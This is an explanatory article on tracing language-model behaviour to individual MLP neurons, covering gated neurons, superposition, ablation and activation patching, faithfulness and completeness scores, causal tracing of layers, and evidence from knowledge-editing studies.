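# Tracing a language model's behaviour to individual neurons: layer search, ranking, thresholds and minimal sets

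## Neurons, the weight vectors attached to them, and how they are tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those scores by the computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One of the field's oldest approaches is to attribute behaviour to single neurons. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected the units of earlier language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation. Researchers now attribute a behaviour to a small group of neurons in a much larger model, and support the claim by changing those neurons' values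 and measuring what happens to the output.

### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block holds an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Neither layer overwrites the vectors. Each computes something new and adds it on, so that every token position carries a running sum, the residual stream:

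stream after block *i* = stream after block *i* − 1 + attention output of block *i* + MLP output of block *i*

After the last block the model multiplies the sum by one more matrix, the unembedding, and the result is the list of logits.

This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer is said to "read" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and to "write" when it adds its result. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

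Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers apply the same weights to each position separately. Earlier words in a sentence can therefore influence an MLP neuron at the last position only through information that attention layers have already moved there.

### A gated neuron, step by step

An MLP layer expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, the activations, and then compresses that list back to the stream's length. Each activation belongs to one neuron. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers, and 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, which makes 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons in total.

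Llama's neurons are gated, as are those of most recent open models. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the stream: a gate vector and an up vector on the input side, and an output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, who call the up vector the "linear input", describe the computation at one token position in roughly these steps:

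1. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Call the result *x*.
2. It takes the dot product of *x* with the gate vector, which gives a number *g*, and the dot product of *x* with the up vector, which gives a number *u*. A dot product is large and positive when two vectors point the same way, near zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they point in opposite directions.
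3. It passes *g* through a function called Swish, which multiplies *g* by a factor between 0 and 1. For large positive *g* the factor is close to 1, so *g* comes through almost unchanged. For large negative *g* the factor is so close to 0 that almost nothing comes through.
4. It multiplies the two results. The activation is Swish(*g*) × *u*.
5. It multiplies the output vector by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream.

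If a neuron has *g* = 2 and *u* = 1.5, Swish(*g*) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 2.64, so the neuron adds 2.64 times its output vector to the stream. If *u* is −1.5 instead, the activation is −2.64 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If *g* is −6 and *u* is 1.5, the activation is about −0.02, and the neuron is effectively off whatever the up vector matches. When *g* is only slightly negative, the neuron is still partly active, but the sign of its activation is reversed. For example, at *g* = −0.5 and *u* = 1.5, Swish(*g*) is about −0.19 and the activation is about −0.28.

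Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the vectors' different roles with a neuron whose gate vector matches "a verb comes next" and whose up and output vectors both match the word "review". When the stream indicates that a verb is coming, the neuron strengthens whatever signal for or against "review" is already there. Otherwise it stays inactive. Large negative activations are therefore normal in a gated model, and a search that keeps only large positive ones will miss half of what such a neuron does.

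The sign of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary, because flipping the signs of its up vector and output vector together reverses it without changing what the model computes. The size is partly arbitrary too, since doubling the up vector and halving the output vector doubles the activation but leaves the neuron's contribution to the stream unchanged. An activation of 5 in one neuron therefore can't be called stronger than an activation of 2 in another without accounting for the lengths of their output vectors.

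In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. The model's 458,752 neurons together have about 5.6 billion weights, roughly 70 per cent of the model. A neuron's weights are the same at every token position, but it has a separate activation at each one, so a ten-token prompt produces more than 4.5 million activations. Some researchers count each neuron once, while others, including Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count it as a separate unit at each position. Counts from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

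### Why the activations come in natural units and the stream does not

The last step of an MLP layer multiplies the activations by a matrix called the down-projection, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. A researcher could break the layer into parts using either the 14,336 activations before this multiplication or the 4,096 numbers after it. The choice matters because only the activations have what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes the individual coordinates special.

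In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. We can apply any rotation of its 4,096-dimensional space to every matrix that writes to the stream and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream. All the dot products and logits stay the same, but each coordinate of the stream now holds a mixture of the old ones. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual coordinate to stand for anything in particular.

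The same trick fails on the activations, because the layer processes each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU, a simpler activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, maps the inputs (1, −1) of two neurons to (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotation also changes the result with Swish and with the neuron-by-neuron multiplication of a gated layer. The only changes of coordinates that leave the network the same are renumbering the neurons and the trivial rescalings above.

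In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than any other, although the rotation argument gives no reason to expect any axis to stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that rotating all the matrices of a trained model barely changed its performance, so the model did not depend on those particular axes. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights happen to be stored.

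Arora and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of coordinates matters in practice. Their task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Using the same scoring method, they looked for small groups of coordinates that would reproduce the behaviour, both among the activations before the down-projection and among the MLP outputs after it. The groups of activations were about 100 times smaller, although there are three and a half times as many activations to choose from. They attribute this difference to the privileged basis. That explanation is a hypothesis, but the difference is large and appeared again in two models of Google's Gemma 2 family. Older reports that "neurons" make poor units therefore need a second look, since some of them tested MLP outputs.

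### Why many researchers left neurons for learned features

A privileged basis makes a network's features somewhat more likely to line up with its neurons, but often they do not. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the subject is plural". In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and anyone who uses one to explain a behaviour has to say which of its features is involved.

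The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread across many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. When directions are only nearly perpendicular, one active feature makes others look slightly active, but this interference does little harm if features are rare and seldom occur together.

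Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, they stored all five in a pentagon.

These were toy networks, and the researchers found it very unclear what to generalise from them to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition as one of the field's hypotheses.

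Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on–off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives the lower loss.

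From about 2022 on, findings of this kind led many researchers to stop using neurons as the unit of analysis and instead learn better units from data. The main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the model under study. Its first half turns the activations into a longer list of feature values. Its second half rebuilds the original activations as a sum of learned directions, one for each active feature. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and large feature values, and the second penalty pushes most feature values to zero. Bricken and colleagues focused on a version that represented 512 neurons with 4,096 features, and tried sizes up to 131,072. By mid-2024 others had trained sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

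Learned features also have drawbacks. They require training an extra network, and its reconstructed activations never exactly match the originals, so part of the model's behaviour ends up in an error term that no feature explains. Still, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), a review by 29 researchers, stated flatly that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components, including neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) now dispute that view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, arguing that neurons are more interpretable than the field had assumed.

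### Four ways to change a neuron's value

A neuron that is active while a model does something may not contribute to it. To test whether it does, researchers run the model, replace the neuron's activation with another value, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the outputs with and without the change. The conclusions they can draw depend on the replacement value.

In the agreement task, for example, the original prompt is "The parents", and the counterfactual prompt, changed as little as possible, is "The parent". The measurement is the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 2.6 on "The parents", 0.4 on "The parent" and 1.5 on average over a balanced set of such phrases. Each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference.

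| Intervention | What the researcher does | Change in logit difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Replaces 2.6 with 0 | −1.3 | What does the neuron contribute in total? |
| Mean ablation | Replaces 2.6 with the average, 1.5 | −0.55 | What does its value on this prompt add to its usual contribution? |
| Resampling | Replaces 2.6 with the value from another prompt, say 2.2 from "The secretaries" | −0.2 | Does it matter that the value came from this prompt and not another? |
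| Activation patching | Copies 2.6 into the run on "The parent", in place of 0.4 | +1.1 | Does this value move a different prompt towards the behaviour? |

Zero ablation is the simplest of the four because it needs no further data. But the neuron may hardly ever be zero in that context. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, and the output may suffer for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's role. Arora and colleagues cite this drawback and use mean ablation for their main results.

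Mean ablation avoids the worst of that problem but requires choosing which prompts to average over. An average over agreement phrases keeps what those phrases share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and removes only what distinguishes them. An average over general text removes more. Suppose a second neuron has an activation of 2.0 on every phrase in the set, with the same effect per unit. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.0, and the other three interventions change nothing. Whether that neuron belongs to "the agreement mechanism" depends on whether the mechanism is meant to include neurons whose activation is the same for singular and plural phrases.

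Resampling always inserts a value that the neuron took on some prompt, whereas a mean may never occur. For example, a neuron that is at 0 half the time and at 4 the other half has a mean of 2. However, a single draw can be misleading. In the table, the sampled prompt "The secretaries" is also plural, so the swap barely lowers the output score. Researchers therefore have to repeat the draw many times or choose the other prompt carefully. Choosing a counterfactual prompt is the most targeted option, because the two runs then differ only in the property under study. In the example, this replaces 2.6 with 0.4 and lowers the output score by 1.1.

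That swap is activation patching in the opposite direction. Both copy a value from one run into another, but for different purposes. Putting the singular value into the plural run tests how much of the behaviour disappears, while putting the plural value into the singular run tests how much of it appears where it was absent. In the invented example both come to 1.1 because the effect is linear. In a real model they can differ widely, because everything downstream of the neuron is nonlinear and the rest of the prompt differs too.

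### Necessity, sufficiency and two scores

These experiments test two separate claims. A group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the group, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. Neither claim implies the other. If either of two neurons can produce "are" by itself, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the model still produces "are" when researchers ablate only one. If the model produces "are" only when both are active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. An experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time will find no effect in the first case and will overestimate each neuron's importance in the second.

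Real behaviours come in degrees, so researchers turn the two claims into scores. They apply them to a circuit, a subset of the model's components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Arora and colleagues take the scores from earlier circuit research. Four measurements go into them, each an average of the logit difference over many prompts: *m*(full) for the intact model, *m*(none) with every neuron ablated, *m*(set only) with everything outside the chosen set ablated, and *m*(rest only) with the chosen set itself ablated. Then

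faithfulness = [*m*(set only) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(full) − *m*(none)]

completeness = [*m*(rest only) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(full) − *m*(none)]

Faithfulness measures the sufficiency of a set of neurons, and its ideal score is 1. Completeness measures necessity, and its ideal score is 0 because nothing outside a complete set can produce the behaviour.

Suppose the intact model has an average logit difference of 4.0, and ablating every neuron reduces it to 0.5. The neurons then account for 3.5. With only the chosen set running, the difference is 3.65, so faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.90, meaning the set reproduces 90% of the neurons' contribution. With the chosen set ablated and the rest running, the difference is 1.2, so completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.20, meaning 20% of that contribution remains without the set.

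Those two scores add up to 1.1. They would sum to 1 if the neurons' effects simply added up. A sum above 1 means the set and the rest of the model can partly substitute for each other, whereas a sum below 1 means they depend on each other, so each does less alone than it contributes in the intact model.

Both scores depend on the type of ablation, so results from zero ablation and mean ablation are not interchangeable. Both also leave out whatever the experimenters never ablated. If the candidates are MLP neurons only, the attention layers keep running, and their share of the behaviour is included in *m*(none) and not in the scores. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons had been working against the behaviour, which indicates a mismatch with the real model, not an especially good circuit. The set of all neurons scores a perfect 1 and 0, so the scores mean little without the number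 of neurons used to reach them.

### From a behaviour to a tested set of neurons

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. Tracing a behaviour to neurons treats neurons as the parts, so most of the work is choosing among 458,752 of them. Researchers first choose a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and prompts that call for it. They then choose a way to measure it, often a logit difference between two tokens. They find the layers that carry the behaviour and rank the neurons there, either by their estimated effect on the measurement or by how well their activations predict the behaviour. They set a cut-off for how many of the top-ranked neurons to keep, then try to shrink that group to a minimal set, which passes a stated test, such as faithfulness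 of at least 0.9, but has no proper subset that passes. Finally, they check whether a different set would also have passed, whether ablating the neurons damages unrelated abilities, whether the result holds on new prompts, and whether the neurons' output vectors point towards the tokens that the explanation predicts.

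## From a behaviour to the layers that carry it

Testing neurons one by one takes a lot of compute, because activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each of millions of activations. Patching whole layers takes far fewer runs. A five-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B needs 480, one for each combination of 32 layers, five positions and three places to patch in each layer. Many researchers therefore first find the layers that carry a behaviour and look for neurons only there. To compare layers, they need a single number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

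### Choosing the prompts

The agreement benchmark that Arora and colleagues used has four kinds of prompt pair. The simplest kind pairs "The parents" with "The parent". Another puts words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", so the model has to ignore "cars". For each kind, they searched for neurons on 300 pairs and tested the result on 40 others.

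The counterfactual prompt determines which layers the search can find. "The parents" and "The parent" both call for a verb, so layers that only detect that a verb is due behave alike on both prompts and drop out of the comparison. If the counterfactual were "Yesterday the", the search would find those layers too. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, makes the same point about indirect object identification, a much-studied task. In an example prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". If researchers replace a name with a random one, they are studying how the model ranks "Mary" above a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary".

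The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run matches a position in the other. The model also has to be able to perform the task, or there is no mechanism to trace. GPT-2 Small, for example, did well at identifying indirect objects but answered only 6 per cent of Mueller and colleagues' simple multiple-choice questions correctly.

### What each metric misses

The usual score for agreement is the logit difference, "are" minus "is", at the last position. Two alternatives use the probabilities that the model computes from all its logits. One is the probability of "are", and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean output, which is the output on the unchanged original prompt in the unchanged model. To compute the divergence, researchers multiply each token's clean probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its clean to its new probability,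 and sum the results. The divergence is zero if the two outputs match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose a model had only three possible next tokens, "are", "is" and "who", with logits of 5, 1 and 4.

| Change to the logits | "are" minus "is" | Probability of "are" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Both verbs rise by 2 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| "who" rises by 3 | 4 | 0.12 | 1.01 |

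The logit difference is the same in all three rows. This is often useful, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the metric because it ignores components that raise every candidate answer equally, such as an attention head that favours all names in the indirect-object task. But in the last row the model has almost stopped producing "are", and the logit difference does not show this. KL divergence detects both changes but does not show which one helped "are" and which one hurt it.

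Probability has a different weakness because it cannot fall below zero. In the indirect-object task, two attention heads in GPT-2 Small work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. On the corrupted prompts, the correct name had a probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. With a stronger corruption, which cut the probability to 0.0005, they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

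Scoring neurons by probability also biases a search towards late layers. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored the neurons of Llama-7B by how much each raised the correct answer's probability, and the top neurons all lay in layers 23 to 31. When they used the logarithm of the probability, the top neurons came from layers 17 to 31. To see why, they moved in 60 equal steps from the vector that enters the first layer to the vector that leaves the last. The log probability rose almost steadily over the first 40 steps, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. An early layer can therefore contribute as much as a late one but receive almost no credit, because the probability barely changes while the answer is still very unlikely.

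Accuracy is even cruder, because it doesn't change until the model's answer does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends recording several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

### Answers of more than one token

Scoring agreement takes one token, but scoring a refusal, a truthful answer or a street address takes more. The common shortcut is to score only the first token, which works only if that token distinguishes the behaviour from its alternative. For example, a refusal may begin "I can't" and a compliant answer "I can", so both start with the same word.

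Many published layer searches avoid the problem by tracing only facts whose answer is a single token. Park and Jo (2026) followed this practice in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They also found that, with Llama's tokenizer, 98 per cent of the target answers in CounterFact, the standard collection of facts, are one token long, compared with only 16 per cent in KAMEL. A layer search on CounterFact therefore tests almost no multi-token answers, which make up most of KAMEL.

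Researchers can instead add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed answer. This measures the probability the model assigns to text it didn't write. The model may assign a true answer a higher probability than a false one, but if both probabilities are tiny, it will usually write something else. In Wang and Veitch (2025), *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, the attention heads whose activations best separated true from false answers seemed to have some advantage over other heads when scored on fixed answers, but none when the researchers graded what the model actually wrote. Grading generated text is closer to measuring the behaviour of interest, but it requires generating and judging a full answer for every patch.

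### Patching one layer at a time

With prompts and a metric in hand, the search runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activations of every layer.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the score.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite one vector with its saved value, and let the model recompute everything after it.
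4. Express the new score as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts: recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual).
5. Repeat for every layer, average over many prompt pairs, and plot recovery against depth.

If the logit difference is 3.0 on the original prompt and −2.0 on the counterfactual, a patch that raises it from −2.0 to −0.5 recovers 1.5 of the 5.0 gap, or 0.30.

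The vector in step 3 can be the residual stream after a block, the block's attention output, or its MLP output. Patching the stream restores everything the model has written at that position so far, while patching one MLP output restores only what that MLP adds.

Patching the stream can't distinguish between layers for "The parents" and "The parent". The two prompts differ only in the last word, and the model processes text from left to right, so the stream at "The" is identical in both runs. Copying the stream at the last position therefore restores the original run completely at every layer, and the curve is flat at 1. The longer pair is more informative because the subject and the point of prediction are at different positions. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

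| Layer | Stream at "secretaries" | Stream at "cars" | Attention output at "cars" | MLP output at "cars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the early layers, the information that the subject is plural sits at "secretaries", and restoring it there restores the verb. Around layer 16, attention copies it to the last position. After that, the residual stream at "secretaries" affects the verb less and less, and in the last layer it cannot affect it, because no attention layer remains to copy from it. The MLP outputs at "cars" matter most around layer 22, so a researcher would look for neurons there.

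The bottom row is always 1.00 because the stream at the last position after the last block determines the logits, so copying it copies the answer. High recovery in the last several layers mostly reflects this, and picking the layer with the highest value in that column will always lead to the top of the network. The useful information is where the curve rises. The columns for attention and MLP outputs do not have this problem, but in GPT-2 models the first MLP layer has a large effect on almost any task, and Zhang and Nanda set its peak aside for that reason.

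### Causal tracing and its successors

This kind of search became widely known through causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The method adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of using a counterfactual prompt. In this example, the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original MLP outputs, ten neighbouring layers at a time, and records how far the probability recovers. Meng's team found that the MLP effects were largest, on average, in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject.

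Zhang and Nanda varied the parts of this method one at a time and found that the clear peak depended on them. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a comparable one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. In some arithmetic tasks, however, the swap gave the sharper result, so noise does not always exaggerate the peak. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak, while restoring five neighbouring layers together gave one 1.75 times as high as the sum of those layers' separate effects. The results also depended on the metric. With swapped subjects, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

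Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from the indirect-object task, where certain heads copy the correct name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads give that name 58 per cent of their attention. When the names are swapped, the heads behave the same way with the roles exchanged. When noise is added, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26 and 21 per cent. The noise removed the information and also disturbed the mechanism that uses it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens where possible and starting with single layers.

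More recent models show a similar peak. Park and Jo found it in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order. They also found a second peak in the upper layers at the position of the answer, mostly in the attention outputs, which they discount because the model reads out its prediction there. They used noise, probability and ten-layer windows, as Meng's team did, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't test those three choices. In the diffusion models they also set whole windows of MLP outputs to zero, and the ranking of layers barely changed. *Moir* (2026) places the peak for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4, with strong effects from layer 2 to layer 8.

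These are averages over hundreds of facts, and results for individual prompts vary widely. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" pointed to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. A few prompts can't show how common such shifts are, but *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a systematic one. The same rule peaked in earlier layers when the prompt gave it as a formula or a description, and in middle layers when the prompt gave a worked instance. A layer found with one type of prompt therefore may not be the peak for another type.

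### Does the located layer predict where an edit works?

Meng's team used their result to decide where to edit a model's knowledge. Their method, ROME, changes the down-projection matrix of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. If tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, editing that layer should work best.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it separately at each of several layers, and compared the tracing effects with the success of the edits. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this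 to 94.8 per cent.

That comparison is slightly weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because edits succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues went on to try four editing methods and four further tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation in edit success. They interpret this to mean that tracing finds where the model carries a fact on its way to the answer, while an edit can override that information from an earlier or later layer.

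Wang and Veitch reached a stronger result with attention heads. To study truthful answering, they picked the 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a standard steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, and adding one at random heads did much less, as expected if the behaviour were localised in the selected heads. But when they optimised the edits instead, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the model for truthfulness. When they optimised edits to one head at a time, five of 24 randomly drawn heads matched the fine-tuned model.

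Researchers who edit models have since moved towards choosing layers by trial. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and found that one fixed layer per model and dataset did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In one of the harder cases, GPT-2 XL on facts from biographies, accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer from causal tracing. Park and Jo also chose their editing layers by direct measurement. In one diffusion model, tracing and editing success were closely correlated across layers (a rank correlation of 0.98), but in the other they diverged.

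*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It used causal localisation to pick a band of layers responsible for an AI agent's failures, and trained only those layers. In a Qwen model, training layers 24 to 31 used 3.3 million adjustable weights instead of 15 million and did almost as well, with a "burden" score of 0.225 against 0.205 (lower is better). Results varied across the five model families tested. The experiment compared the chosen band with unrestricted training but not with an equally large band picked at random, which would be the more useful comparison given Wang and Veitch's work.

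A successful edit shows that later layers respond to a signal placed at a given point in the network, but not that the unedited model ever places one there. Ablation is better evidence for tracing a behaviour to neurons, since it removes something the model was already doing.

### From attention heads to single units

How far a located mechanism can be narrowed down may depend on the model. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained a record with a website's name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of the two. They removed each attention head separately and measured how much the log probability of the answer's first token dropped. For an IP address, that token covers at most the opening digits. They took the 50 heads whose removal caused the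 largest drops and patched them between this prompt and one that had the same record but asked for the website's category. They then discarded heads that mattered as much for unrelated questions and heads that reacted to networking vocabulary without any record.

Between one and nine heads survived in each model, out of 128 to 1,152 candidates. A simple classifier applied to those heads' outputs identified, with 99.5 to 100 per cent accuracy, whether the model was retrieving network information. To test whether the heads also cause the retrieval, the researchers copied the heads' outputs into the model's run on the prompt that asked for the category. This raised the log probability of the address in every model, and by more than copying the outputs of the same number of random heads did. The rise ranged from 0.18 in the smallest Gemma model, which multiplies the probability by 1.2, to 9.35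 in one Qwen model, which multiplies it by more than 10,000.

The opposite test, which replaced the heads' outputs in the retrieval prompt, changed almost nothing in several models, partly because of the metric. These models already gave the answer a log probability of about −0.0001, which is so close to the maximum of zero that a small drop in the answer's logit barely changes it. A logit difference would have shown such a drop more clearly.

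The researchers then looked for a single neuron that could replace the heads. By "neuron" they mean one dimension of an attention head's output, not a hidden unit of an MLP layer. A Qwen3-8B head has 128 of these dimensions. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The new data came from a different source of network records, with trivia questions as negatives.

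| Model | Heads kept | Best single dimension, original data | Best single dimension, new data | All kept heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

On the original data, a single dimension performed as well as the whole head in three models and nearly as well in a fourth. In Qwen3-8B, the best dimension did no better than a random one, although the whole head scored perfectly. On the new data, the single dimensions were far less useful, and three fell below chance. Kadir and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many dimensions of a head, but they did not test this directly.

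One reason to expect difficulty in tracing a behaviour to individual output dimensions of a standard attention head is that nothing in the architecture acts on those dimensions separately. Like the residual stream, the head's output therefore has no privileged basis. MLP activations do have one, so the failure in Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

In both Gemma models, the classifier for the heads also fired on every retrieval question that came without a record. Only the control prompts showed that its near-perfect accuracy partly reflected the wording of the question.

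### Layers that a search misjudges

Researchers can also look for layers by reading information out of the residual stream, for example by multiplying the stream after each block by the unembedding matrix and checking which tokens score highest. This takes much less compute than patching, but the answer may be readable at a layer that didn't compute it, because the stream still holds what earlier layers wrote. Information can also be readable long before it has its main effect. In Benz and colleagues' Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 2 or 3, whereas causal tracing pointed to layer 14 or 18, depending on the wording.

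A layer search can also miss an effect that is spread across many layers. If eight layers each recover 6 per cent of the effect and a researcher keeps only layers above 10 per cent, the search returns nothing, although together the eight layers may account for about half the behaviour. Ablating one layer at a time can also miss layers that contribute, when later layers compensate for the loss.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that similar tasks can differ in how widely the computation is spread across a model's components. In two tasks, a model had to track a state that changed according to the rules of a mathematical group, Q8 in one and D8 in the other. In both, the state occupied only one or two directions of a stream with 3,584 dimensions. For Q8, cutting one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the measured effect. For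 D8, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent, and cutting a route of four connections removed 69 per cent. A search for a single responsible layer would have succeeded for Q8 but given a misleading answer for D8, and a researcher could not have predicted this from how the model stored the state.

One response to this is to patch windows of layers, but that produces the inflated peaks that Zhang and Nanda describe. A window's score measures the effect of patching all its layers together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the centre layer.

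Some researchers skip the layer search and rank neurons from all layers together. Arora and colleagues score every MLP neuron using gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones. Yu and Ananiadou score neurons with a formula that needs no patching. Ranking all layers together makes a group spread over 20 layers as easy to find as one in a single layer. But the scores must be comparable across layers, and a score can favour certain depths, as probability did in Llama-7B. A layer-by-layer patching curve is a useful check for this. If nearly all the top-ranked neurons lie in the last few layers but patching shows MLP effects in the middle of the network, the score is the first thing to examine.

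## Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the output

The most direct way to rank neurons is to patch them one at a time. A researcher replaces each neuron's activation on the original prompt with its counterfactual value and ranks the neurons by how much this lowers the logit difference, from most to least.

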